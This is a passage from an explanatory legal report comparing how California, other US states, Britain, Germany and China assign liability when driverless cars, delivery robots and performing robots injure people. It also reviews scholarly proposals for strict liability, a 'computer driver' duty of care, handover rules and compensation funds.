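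Suppose the delivery robot has learned to cut corners at busy junctions. Its manufacturer can no longer argue that no human is responsible because the robot developed this habit by itself. The manufacturer can still argue that heavy rain caused the collision, or that the supervisor ignored a clear alert, because the statute expressly keeps every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". That phrase covers the supervisor, the city that neglected the kerb, and a hacker.

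Almost nobody seems to have used the forbidden argument. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reported that there was no known case in which it had succeeded. Its one example was a Canadian case in which Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot, which had promised a passenger a nonexistent discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) called the argument a "theoretical defense" that would probably fail in California anyway.

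The technology trade group TechNet nevertheless warned the Assembly that the bill risked creating strict liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later jointly told the Senate that a court might read the bill as excluding evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The committees answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case. According to the floor analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*, amendments of 2 September 2025 then clarified which defences and evidence remained. The final text protects all three kinds of evidence the opponents had named.

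According to the Assembly analysis, defendants were expected to argue that an AI system acted unforeseeably, and the bill was meant to bar that argument. Under the compromise that was enacted, however, they can present evidence on foreseeability. A manufacturer apparently may argue that no competent engineer could have predicted what its robot did, even though it may not argue that the robot decided by itself, and the engineers' testimony might be much the same in either case. A judge could tell the jury to use the testimony only in deciding whether the manufacturer was careless, but it is hard to guess how much difference that would make.

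Writing in February, the lawyer Zaharoff (2026) expected the courts to determine how far California's new AI laws reach. No published ruling appears to have applied this one yet. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems right. It stops a company from assigning fault to software that cannot pay. But nothing in the statute prevents jurors from moving that fault to the victim or the user, as some of the mock jurors described earlier did when they had to take fault away from an AI system.

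### American states that name a legal driver

Traffic laws assume that every moving car has a driver, so states that allow driverless cars have had to say who or what that is. They have chosen differently:

- **Florida** treats the automated driving system itself as the operator while it is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car.
- **Texas**, in a 2017 law, made the owner of the driving system the operator, but solely for deciding whether the car obeyed traffic law.
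- **Michigan** treats the system as the driver for traffic law. It also has a scheme for carmakers that run their own driverless fleets, under which the carmaker assumes liability for each incident in which the system is at fault.
- **Tennessee** treats the system as the driver when deciding whether the car's owner is liable, provided that the system was fully engaged and that people were operating it reasonably and in line with the manufacturer's instructions.
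- **California** has let police send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer since July 2026 when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

These laws remove the simplest form of the human-in-the-loop defence, because under them a passenger in the back of a robotaxi is not its driver. They help an injured pedestrian much less. Florida law treats the software as the "operator", but software owns nothing and so cannot pay damages. Florida courts have long held car owners liable for the negligence of people they allow to drive, but a court would have to decide whether a program can be negligent in the same way. The state's insurance rule helps the pedestrian more, because it requires driverless ride services to carry at least $1 million of cover.

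Michigan's law comes closest to naming who must pay, but because it uses the words "at fault", a carmaker can still argue that ice was to blame and that the system drove as well as anyone could have. Tennessee's proviso similarly leaves room for the human-in-the-loop defence. If the owner ignored an instruction to clean the sensors, the manufacturer can argue that the owner should be liable for the crash. None of these rules helps much with partly automated cars such as George McGee's Tesla, because the person in the driver's seat is still the legal driver.

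### Britain: the insurer pays first

To help victims get compensated, section 2 of Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable for death, injury or property damage when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person does not have to prove a defect or carelessness. If the law allows a vehicle to go uninsured, as it does for some public bodies, the owner is liable instead.

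The insurer has few defences. The Act treats an accident as caused by the vehicle even if the vehicle was only part of the cause, so the insurer is still liable when rain, a broken kerb or another driver also contributed. If the victim was careless too, the court reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault, as it would in an ordinary crash. For example, if a self-driving car injures a pedestrian who loses £100,000 and is 25% at fault, the insurer pays £75,000, even if the person in the driver's seat and the city also made mistakes.

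Causation still matters in borderline cases. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the robotaxi's path. Under the British Act, an insurer could argue that the robotaxi had no chance of stopping and so did not cause its first impact with her. The Act does not define "cause" closely enough to settle the point. Causation would be straightforward for the dragging that followed, because the robotaxi moved off by itself with the woman underneath.

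People who used the car have less protection than bystanders. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident happened wholly because that person negligently let the car start driving itself when this was inappropriate. A policy can also exclude an insured person's own injuries if they made forbidden changes to the software, or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. In those cases the insurer must generally still pay other victims, though it may be able to recover the money from the insured person.

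After paying, the insurer can sue anyone who would have been liable to the victim, including the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then blame the weather or the owner, but it faces a company with engineers, lawyers and perhaps 50 similar claims instead of an injured individual with none of these. As with drones, however, the insurer may decide that suing is not worth the expert fees.

The Act covers only vehicles that can safely drive themselves without anyone monitoring them. A car with driver assistance does not qualify, so anyone it hits must still prove negligence or a defect. A pedestrian hit by a pavement robot can rely on the Act only if the robot is a motor vehicle that the government has approved as self-driving.

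### Britain: the user-in-charge

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with criminal responsibility and safety regulation. It creates a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control of an authorised vehicle while its self-driving feature is engaged. The user-in-charge does not commit an offence that arises from the way the vehicle drives, such as running a red light or dangerous driving. Prosecutors can still charge a user-in-charge who is drunk or uninsured, because those offences do not depend on how the vehicle drives. The immunity also excludes parking offences.

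A car that needs help issues a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. To win authorisation, a car with this feature has to meet several conditions:

- The person must be able to perceive the demand, including a person with a disability who may legally drive.
- The period must be long enough for them to prepare and then take over.
- The car must go on driving itself safely and legally during that period.
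- The car must be able to deal safely with a person who never responds, for example by stopping.

Uber's car in Tempe, which alerted its human supervisor only at the last moment, would have failed almost all of the British scheme's requirements. The scheme does not let a company hand over control when it is too late for the human to prevent harm and then treat the human as responsible.

The immunity ends when the person takes control or when the transition period runs out, whichever comes first. A user-in-charge may therefore look away from the road but risks losing the immunity by falling asleep. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose joint report led to the Act, also recommended denying immunity to anyone who deliberately alters the system so that it runs where it is not designed to. Once the person has taken over, they are an ordinary driver again, and a court has to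 judge them by what a careful driver could have done in the seconds available.

A crash just after a handover shows how the two Acts fit together. Suppose the car drifts towards a barrier, issues a takeover demand, and hits a cyclist two seconds after the person takes the wheel. The cyclist would argue that the car caused the accident while it was still driving itself, which would make the insurer liable under the 2018 Act. If the court disagrees, the cyclist has to prove that the person who took over was negligent, and someone with two seconds to react may not have been. The same motor insurer would probably be involved either way, but it might owe nothing in the second case.

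The 2024 Act holds an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or the software developer, answerable in place of the driver. This company must keep the vehicle up to the standard for authorisation, and the Act requires safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix problems, or withdraw the authorisation. Giving regulators false safety information, or hiding safety information from them, is a crime. A licensed operator must oversee vehicles that have no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis.

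The 2018 Act's provisions on insurers have been in force since April 2021, but they had little to apply to because the government had not listed any vehicles as self-driving. The 2024 Act became law on 20 May 2024, but most of it cannot take effect until regulations are made. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026, and said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Until authorisation of self-driving vehicles begins, a British motorist whose car steers itself is still the driver and can be prosecuted for what the car does.

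### Germany: the keeper and the technical supervisor

German law reaches a similar result through a much older rule. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a car is strictly liable if the car's operation kills or injures someone or damages property, whether a person or a computer was steering. The keeper avoids liability only in cases of force majeure. Rain, glare and black ice do not qualify because they are ordinary parts of driving, but a cyberattack is harder to classify.

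In 2017 Germany allowed cars that let the driver look away from the road. The driver must stay ready to take over, and must do so when the car asks or when conditions obviously no longer suit the system. German law presumes the driver was at fault in a crash, but the driver can rebut this by showing they used the system properly. The keeper pays whether or not the driver was at fault. These cars must record when control passes between driver and system, and the keeper must give the records to anyone who needs them for a claim. An injured pedestrian can therefore get at least some of the facts that took years to emerge in *Benavides*.

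A 2021 law went further and allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely. When the vehicle reaches its limits, it must recognise this, stop safely and propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve or reject. The supervisor does not have to watch the video constantly. This role is close to what the Tempe evidence suggests a remote person can do.

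If a driverless shuttle hits a pedestrian after the supervisor approved a bad manoeuvre, the payments go like this:

1. The keeper's insurer pays the pedestrian, who can claim from it directly without proving that anyone was careless.
2. The pedestrian can also sue the supervisor for negligence. The law requires the keeper's insurance to cover the supervisor, so the money would normally come from the same insurer.
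3. The insurer can seek repayment from the manufacturer if a defect contributed to the accident. It normally cannot recover from the supervisor, because the supervisor is one of the people it insures.

The keeper and its insurer therefore gain nothing by blaming the supervisor, though the manufacturer may still do so to reduce what it repays. The keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries is limited to €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated or autonomous driving function was in use. A pedestrian's own fault reduces the award.

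Delivery robots expose a gap in strict liability, which generally does not cover vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h. The 2021 law made an exception for vehicles driving under their autonomous function, but it was written with approved road vehicles in mind. A pavement robot that moves at walking pace may well fall outside the exception, in which case its victim would have to prove negligence or rely on the EU's new product liability law. A slow robot does less damage than a car, but it moves among people who are not expecting a vehicle.

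### China: drivers who use assistance systems

Chinese courts hold drivers to a strict standard in criminal law but also allow victims to pursue carmakers. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued five guiding cases on road safety crimes, which clarified that drivers remain fully responsible after switching on an assistance system, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) explains that this applies even to someone who has left the driver's seat.

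*读懂最高法新规* (安, 2026) recounts one extreme case. In September 2025 a drunk man named Wang fitted a device that kept his car's assistance system from detecting that nobody was paying attention, then went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car drove for 20 minutes before it stopped. A court sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan. Few people would call Wang a moral crumple zone, but the rule also covers a sober driver who has not tampered with the system and looks away for three seconds.

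Compensation follows different rules. On 7 September 2026 the same court published an opinion on AI disputes, reproduced in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). It bases liability on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. For cars, it leaves the existing traffic and product liability rules in place. Compulsory motor insurance pays first, up to a fairly low limit. Above that limit, the Road Traffic Safety Law makes the motorist's side pay the losses of a pedestrian who was not at fault, and reduces the amount if the pedestrian was.

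The opinion also allows an injured person to sue the driver and the carmaker together when a defect and the driver's carelessness combine to cause the same harm. It points to article 1172 of the Civil Code, under which each wrongdoer pays its own share and they split the loss equally if nobody can determine the shares. For a loss of 1 million yuan that insurance does not cover, the results would be:

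| What the court can establish | Driver owes | Carmaker owes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 67% responsible, carmaker 33% | 670,000 yuan | 330,000 yuan |
| Both responsible, shares unclear | 500,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |
| No defect proven | 1,000,000 yuan | Nothing |

The equal split could give a carmaker that thinks the driver was mostly to blame a reason to produce the data that would prove it. The court can also order manufacturers, sellers and operators to supply complete driving records, and the opinion supports claims by consumers who were misled about what a car could do. 刘 (2026), in *临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, suggests that carmakers may no longer be able to escape blame by arguing that a system switched itself off a second before impact.

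That is probably too optimistic, since the injured person still has to prove a defect. 安 reports that the court's commentary recommends suing both parties because a driver may have neither money nor enough insurance. Suing both does add a second source of payment, but under article 1172 the carmaker does not take over the share of a driver who cannot pay, so in the first line of the table the victim would collect 330,000 yuan and lose the rest. The opinion does not cover how to divide fault for cars that really drive themselves. Zhang Li, a law professor, told 安 that people inside such a car might still have some duty to supervise it, which future cases will have to settle.

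### China: humanoid robots and robot waiters

Robots that perform, serve food or entertain children have no equivalent of compulsory motor insurance, and most disputes seem to end in private payments. In November 2025 a humanoid robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the upper lip after the staff member demonstrating it misjudged the safe distance. Her parents settled about nine months later on undisclosed terms, according to *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026).

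In March 2026, four humanoid robots were performing at a shopping centre in Linyi. Staff had put up a cordon and told people to keep back, but some children climbed over it, and a robot performing martial arts struck a boy with its leg. According to 法治日报's *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026), the rental company paid all his medical and nutrition costs. The company had a plausible argument that the boy and his parents were to blame. But it also admitted that the robot could not promptly interrupt a routine once it had received the command. This raises the question of whether the manufacturer was also responsible, which nobody seems to have asked in court.

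Luo Sikai, a lawyer whom 胡 interviewed, sets out who should pay. The company operating the robot is liable if it or its employee was at fault. The venue is secondarily liable if it failed to keep visitors safe, and can reclaim what it pays from the operator. The manufacturer is liable only if someone proves a defect. Luo adds that traffic police issue an official finding of responsibility after a car crash, but a person hurt by a robot has no such neutral report and may have to sue to get one.

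This arrangement puts nearly all the pressure on the person holding the controller. A former robot renter told 胡 that operators need no licence and can learn the job in an hour or two. An engineer in the same article said that performers often leave the robots' force and range of movement at maximum for effect. The rental company and the manufacturer could change those choices, and a better-trained operator might not make up for them.

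In March 2024, a delivery robot in a Chaozhou restaurant knocked over a child not quite four years old who was running around, cutting the child's eyebrow. The family asked for just over 10,000 yuan. The restaurant said its staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch her child, but the court found too little evidence that the restaurant had met its duty to keep customers safe. The court also found that the guardian had been careless, and it ordered the restaurant to pay 50% of the loss (方, 2026, *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？*).

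The split between restaurant and parent seems reasonable, but it left out the robot's design. A restaurant robot should be designed to handle running children. An expert would have had to determine whether this one could have detected the child in time, and that would have cost far more than the claim was worth. The new opinion lets people ask the court to collect evidence they cannot get themselves, which may help in such small cases if judges are willing to do it.

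Insurance is developing slowly. An insurance employee told 胡 that her company sells cover for injuries to third parties but negotiates each policy because it has no settled standards for assigning blame. Luo says insurers also lack past claims on which to base prices. Until cover is common or compulsory, an injured child's compensation will depend partly on whether the rental company can afford to pay generously.

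### How the laws compare

In every row of the table, the injured person is a bystander whose own carelessness can reduce the award. "Supervisor" includes a driver or a user-in-charge.

| Law | Who pays the victim first | Do the surroundings excuse them? | Does the supervisor's fault excuse them? | Who can be pursued afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 316 | Whichever defendant the victim proves liable | Yes, if they defeat causation or foreseeability | It can reduce the share owed, and occasionally end the claim | Other wrongdoers, under ordinary rules |
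| US state laws on the legal driver | Usually nobody in particular; in Michigan's fleet scheme, the carmaker | Often, because fault or a defect still matters | Not a passenger's; a remote employee's fault usually falls on the employer | Other wrongdoers, under ordinary rules |
| Britain, self-driving vehicles | The insurer, or the owner of a lawfully uninsured vehicle | No, if the vehicle was at least part of the cause | No | The manufacturer and anyone else liable to the victim |
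| Germany, motor vehicles | The keeper's insurer | Only in cases of force majeure | No | The manufacturer, if a defect contributed |
| China, assisted driving | The compulsory insurer, then the motorist's side | Not against a blameless pedestrian | No, but a carmaker owes only its own share | The carmaker or seller, if the car was defective |
| China, performing and serving robots | The operator, if at fault | Yes, if the operator took proper care | No, if the supervisor is the operator's employee | The manufacturer, if someone proves a defect |
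| EU product liability directive | The manufacturer of a defective product | Only if they show there was no defect or that it did not cause the harm | No, if a defect was also a cause | Other wrongdoers, under national law |

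## Proposals to widen or narrow liability

Most of the compensation laws in the previous section apply to cars on public roads. Someone hit by a pavement robot usually has to prove negligence or a defect, and so does someone hit by a driverless car in much of the United States. Some legal scholars want manufacturers to pay without proof of a defect. Others would still require fault but define it so that victims can prove it more easily. Florida legislators have considered a bill that would protect manufacturers.

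### What strict liability changes

A company that takes reasonable care is not liable in negligence for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability it pays for those too, which affects both how carefully it works and how much it uses its machines.

Buiten and colleagues illustrate the effect on care with a failure that would cause €1 million in harm. The best balance of cost and safety would leave a 1% chance of failure, but the company has let the chance rise to 5%. A finely tuned fault rule would charge the company only for the extra risk, which is four-fifths of the total, so it would pay €800,000 if the failure happened. Strict liability would charge the full €1 million. Multiplying each payment by the chance of failure gives the company's expected cost:

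| Rule | At 5% risk | At 1% risk | Saved by cutting the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | €40,000 | €0 | €40,000 |
| Strict liability | €50,000 | €10,000 | €40,000 |

The saving is the same under both rules, so in theory they encourage the same care. But the fault rule works only if a court can calculate both percentages, which is hard when the machine learned its behaviour from data. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm.

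The rules differ more in their effect on how much the robots are used. Suppose a company builds and runs its own delivery robots and makes $3 on each trip. In heavy rain, even with every sensible precaution, a trip causes an average of $5 in injuries. If the company is liable only for negligence, it keeps the $3 and pedestrians bear the $5. Under strict liability, it could not avoid paying by blaming the rain, so it would lose $2 on each trip and would either keep the robots indoors or charge customers at least $2 more.

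That could backfire if customers switched to van deliveries and a van trip in the same weather caused $7 in injuries. Buiten and colleagues accept that strict liability can discourage machines that are safer than the alternative. The problem arises here because the robot company pays for all its accidents while the van company pays only for careless ones. Strict liability for both would remove the distortion.

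Strict liability can also make other people less careful. Victims who are always fully compensated have no financial reason to take care, although few pedestrians would risk injury because they expected compensation. Reducing compensation when victims are partly at fault, as Britain and the EU do, largely solves this problem. The delivery company is a bigger concern because it may train its supervisors badly if the manufacturer always pays. The manufacturer therefore needs a right to recover part of the compensation from the company.

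### Payment without proof of a defect

In 2014, the law professor David Vladeck proposed strict liability for crashes in which a driverless car injures someone and nobody can fairly trace the cause to human error or a defect. The victim would have to prove only that the car caused the injury. If the evidence pointed to human error or a defect, the ordinary rules would apply.

Under Vladeck's rule, a manufacturer could still blame a storm or a supervisor if it had good evidence that one of them caused the crash. It could no longer win by suggesting several possible causes and leaving the victim to rule them out. The rule might have helped Michael Payne's estate if it had covered factory robots.

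Smart and colleagues quote Vladeck's four reasons for making a company pay when it did nothing provably wrong, though this may seem unfair, especially if its cars are safer than human drivers. Blameless victims deserve compensation; the car's creators can absorb the cost or spread it through prices; both sides avoid expensive litigation; and companies can plan better under a predictable rule than under an uncertain search for fault.

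The saving in litigation costs is doubtful, because the parties might spend just as much arguing about whether a crash was inexplicable. Vladeck partly addresses this by inferring a defect from the accident itself. He also recognizes that a carmaker could not recover anything from its sensor and software suppliers without knowing what had failed, so he suggests making all the companies that built the car jointly liable, or giving the car legal personality and its own insurance.

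In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) propose that manufacturers of highly automated vehicles pay for injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, whether or not there was a defect. The victim's claim would not depend on what caused the crash, even if the cause were known to be the weather or a remote assistant's mistake. In exchange, the scheme would largely replace lawsuits against manufacturers. It would start only once such vehicles were common.

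The model is workers' compensation. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* likewise compares carmakers and consumers to management and labour a century ago, who had to find common ground.

Under the scheme, it would be hard to decide which injuries arise from a vehicle's operation. If it covered the robotaxi's first impact in the Cruise crash, Cruise would pay for harm it may have had no chance of preventing. Supporters can reply that workers' compensation has always had similar borderline cases, and that a manufacturer with millions of vehicles can budget for them. The scheme also would not have helped the victims in *Benavides*, because Autopilot needs a human driver and is not highly automated in this sense.

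### A duty of care for the "computer driver"

*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2024), by law professor William Widen and engineer Philip Koopman, proposes a statute that would create a legal fiction called the "computer driver". The computer driver would be negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have driven in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would pay. The victim would not need an expert to explain why the software made a mistake, just as someone hit by a human driver who ran a red light does not need an expert to explain why the driver ran it.

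The victim would then have to prove what the car did, often from video, instead of finding a flaw in the code. A manufacturer could blame rain, but a careful human slows down in rain, and a court would expect the car to do the same. Black ice that no attentive driver could have seen would remain a good defence. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, specifies a "reasonable driver", not an average one. Product liability would remain available, but victims of everyday crashes would not have to depend on it.

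In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) also prefers negligence. He calls "strict" product liability a "zombie regime", which fairly describes how it treats design defects.

#### The handover rule

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, divide driving into four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Their rules for moving between modes determine whether the human or the computer driver has primary responsibility at each moment. They want clear limits on when the human can be at fault, because otherwise the complexity of shared control could shield manufacturers from too much liability.

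The proposed statute would set a period after a car asks its driver to take over during which the driver cannot be at fault as a matter of law. If a legislature chose ten seconds and the car drifted into a cyclist four seconds after the request, the manufacturer could not shift any of the fault to the driver. After ten seconds, a jury could consider whether the driver had reacted reasonably. Any fixed period will be too short for some emergencies and too long for others, but engineers can design for a rule they know in advance, and courts don't have to examine each driver's reaction time.

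In supervisory mode the driver can still be at fault. Koopman adds two conditions to keep the driver from becoming a moral crumple zone. The car must monitor the driver effectively, and the driver is required to intervene only when a reasonable person would know to do so. George McGee would probably have been at fault under the second condition, but his 23 lockouts would have been evidence that Tesla had not met the first.

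#### Whether a human is the right comparison

A self-driving car may make mistakes that no human driver would make and still crash less often overall. Its manufacturer could reasonably object to paying for a strange error if the car has prevented ten ordinary crashes. But a human driver who runs one red light after 30 safe years also has to pay the person they hit, and a car that crashes less often will generate fewer claims.

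The comparison can also be too lenient. Uber's radar may have detected Elaine Herzberg before even an attentive driver could have seen her. A manufacturer should not escape liability for ignoring its own sensors just because human eyes are worse. Product liability could cover such cases, though the victim would again need experts.

Widen and Koopman have another reason for calling the software a driver. In the United States, federal regulators set standards for vehicle equipment, while states regulate drivers. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they warn that if software counted only as equipment, responsibility for deciding who is liable could shift from the states to the federal government. They also reject the industry's claim that existing law is sufficient. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), they ask who would be guilty if a car ran a red light and killed someone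 without prompting its occupant to take over.

### Fault as a failure to test and to teach

Smart and colleagues would base fault on poor testing and communication. They distinguish developers, who make the underlying technology, procurers, who assemble it into a product for a particular use, and end users. The table applies their four kinds of failure to the delivery robot:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who should have acted |
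|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | The sensors or software misidentify something | The robot does not recognise a person under an umbrella | The developer, by telling the procurer that this could happen |
| Semantic | The software does not do what people meant | "Stop for pedestrians" leaves out someone kneeling to tie a shoe | Both, by agreeing on what "pedestrian" covers |
| Testing | A necessary test is missing | Engineers tested the robot in rain and in darkness, but never in both | Mainly the developer, or a procurer that did not explain where it would use the robot |
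| Warning | Users do not learn about a danger they could avoid | Nobody tells the delivery company to keep the robot indoors in heavy rain | The procurer, or the developer if it kept the limit to itself |

Whoever failed to test or communicate would be at fault, and a jury could divide the damages based on the missing test or message. The victim would need the companies' test records and correspondence, but an expert could often identify a missing test without explaining how a neural network reached its decision.

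The environment defence would then depend on whether reasonable testing would have revealed the danger. The human-in-the-loop defence would succeed if a clear warning had given the user a real chance to avoid the harm. If no warning could make a task safe, the company would have to redesign the machine. Smart and colleagues argue that this applies to sudden handovers. They quote a report that Ford engineers monitoring automated cars dozed off so often that Ford decided to skip that level of automation.

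An injured pedestrian might still go uncompensated if the developer had tested thoroughly and warned the delivery company, the company had kept its robots indoors during heavy rain, and the injury happened in some other rare situation that nobody had thought of. Smart and colleagues do not claim that their theory is always the best one. They also leave open how much testing is enough and how to check that a simulator resembles a real street. A court would need answers to both questions, or manufacturers might treat extensive test records as proof of care.

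Rachum-Twaig (2020) argues that strict liability, negligence and compulsory no-fault insurance are each inadequate for AI-based robots, and suggests adding specific duties to existing law. These include monitoring robots after sale, building in an emergency stop and supplying software fixes. A company would be liable if it broke any of these duties, and could still face an ordinary claim if it met them all. A list of specific duties is easier to apply than a general duty to test, but legislators would have to keep it up to date.

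### When several companies share the blame

Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrower change, joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The rule is meant to keep a victim's compensation from falling when blame that jurors first place on an AI system shifts to the user. The same rule could apply to robots.

The victim would have to prove that a company's carelessness contributed to the injury. The company could still argue that it had been careful and that the rain or the supervisor was the only cause. If that failed, the victim could collect the same amount from the company even if a supervisor was partly at fault, but any fault of the victim's own would reduce that amount.

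The usual objection is that a company with 1% of the fault could owe nearly the whole award. Nguyen and colleagues limit that risk by applying the rule only to careless defendants, who could also seek contribution from the others. Another problem for robots is that the word "uses" could make a supervisor personally liable for everything. An employer would normally pay for its employee, but a legislature adopting the rule should say so. Colorado has gone in the opposite direction for some discrimination claims. Its 2026 law divides liability between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems according to their relative fault.

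Joint liability may not make a machine safer. Buiten and colleagues explain why with a machine that is safe only if two companies both take care. Suppose a sensor supplier and a software company can together cut the risk of a €1 million accident from 5% to 3%, which prevents €20,000 of expected harm. The precautions are worth taking because they cost €15,000 in total, €12,000 for the supplier and €3,000 for the software company. But if a court cannot tell who was careless and splits the loss equally, the supplier will not take its precautions, because spending €12,000 would save it only €10,000.

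Joint liability with the damages split equally between the companies produces the same result. Buiten and colleagues show that charging each company €400,000 after an accident would restore the incentive, because at a 5% risk each would expect to pay €20,000. But a court would need to know both probabilities, and the payments would total only €800,000. Better records would help more, since a company that expects its carelessness to show up in the logs can't count on sharing the damages.

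Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, prefer to name one responsible party in advance, so that a victim always knows whom to claim from. German law already does much the same with the keeper of a car. Buiten and colleagues would hold liable whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. That may be the manufacturer for a fully autonomous robot and the operator for one that needs careful supervision.

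### Compensation funds

A fund financed by a levy on manufacturers or operators could compensate people injured by robots. The victim would have to prove the injury and the robot's part in it, but not a defect or anyone's carelessness. Blaming the surroundings or a human supervisor would not affect the payment. The fund could also compensate someone hit by a drone whose owner nobody can find.

The United States has used this approach for childhood vaccines since the 1980s. A tax on each dose finances a fund, and injured people must apply to it before they can sue the manufacturer. New Zealand's public scheme goes further. It covers nearly all accidental injuries and bars most lawsuits for compensation.

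Funds can weaken the incentive to build safer machines, a drawback of the Danish patient scheme described earlier. If every manufacturer pays $100 per robot, one that spends $50 on a better rain sensor still pays $100. The fund could instead charge according to each model's accident record, much as insurers do. But a new model has no record, and a small manufacturer might have only one accident in ten years. The fund could also reclaim money from the manufacturer if the fund finds a defect.

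A special fund for robot injuries may also treat victims unequally. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would receive money without proving fault, while one hit by a careful cyclist delivering the same meal might get nothing. New Zealand avoids this by covering both. A robot fund is easier to justify when the machine makes proof unusually difficult than when the cause is an ordinary mechanical failure, such as a wheel coming off.

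### The case for keeping existing law

Hubbard rejects both no-fault compensation schemes and special protection for manufacturers, which he treats as a subsidy. In his view, existing law allocates the costs of injuries fairly and has not unduly hindered robotics.

He also warns that preventing injuries can limit a robot's usefulness too much. Manufacturers have traditionally kept dangerous robots behind barriers, made them stop when people approach or left a human in charge. But a large robot that helps a disabled person out of bed cannot work behind a fence, and one that needs a full-time supervisor saves little labour. A rule that made the manufacturer pay for every injury might keep such a robot off the market even if it did far more good than harm.

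Courts have adapted product law to new technology before. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* notes that Chrysler advertised a speed-control device called "Auto-Pilot" in 1958, and argues that the law can also cope with autonomous vehicles. Smith's *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017) concludes that existing law is imperfect but probably compatible with automated driving.

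These arguments are persuasive for deaths and severe injuries, where the damages are large enough to pay for experts. They are weaker for smaller claims, because the law can't encourage good design if no one can afford to sue.

### Whether liability delays safer machines

Smith expects total crash costs to fall but the automated driving industry to bear a larger share of them, "a bigger slice of a smaller pie." Today, negligent drivers and their insurers pay for most crashes. When software does the driving, more of the remaining crashes lead to claims against manufacturers. If total crash costs fell from $100 million to $30 million while the manufacturers' share rose from 5% to 80%, manufacturers would pay $24 million instead of $5 million. Marchant (2020) also thinks manufacturers could pay more even as crashes fall, and expects jurors to be especially harsh on unfamiliar AI, awarding punitive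 damages more often and in larger amounts.

Smith explains how this could lead to more deaths. A company that expects high liability costs may raise its prices, and one that cannot predict them may delay its launch. Either way, people keep driving older and more dangerous cars. Smith put American road deaths at about 35,000 a year. If automated driving could eventually prevent half of them, reaching that point a year late would mean about 17,500 more deaths.

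But liability costs also fall as a machine gets safer. Suppose human drivers' insurers pay for 60% of the harm in crashes, because some crashes involve no provable negligence, and the manufacturer of a driverless car pays for 100%. The car will still have lower liability costs per mile if it causes less than 60% of the harm that human drivers do. Strict liability would put it at a disadvantage only if it were just modestly safer than human drivers.

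#### The crash records

Recent figures for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, are far better than that threshold. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a study of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars.

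Waymo helped produce both studies and chooses where its cars drive. The distance driven is also too short to measure the rate of deaths. Smith's figures of 35,000 deaths and three trillion miles a year imply about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the distance in the 2025 study. The results do not apply to driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, drones or pavement robots.

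A good average also can't settle an individual claim. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Federal investigators began examining whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. Widen and Koopman would ask a similar question, and a reasonable driver might have been going slower even if they reacted no faster.

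Waymo covered these miles without general immunity from American tort law, so liability has not prevented a safer machine from reaching the public. Liability may still have slowed Waymo's expansion or deterred smaller companies without a wealthy parent. Buiten and colleagues share the concern about start-ups. Compulsory insurance could help these companies, though it can also weaken their incentive to reduce risk. Buiten and colleagues add that liability can encourage innovation, because companies invest in safer designs and customers are more willing to trust the product.

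### Bills to limit or extend liability

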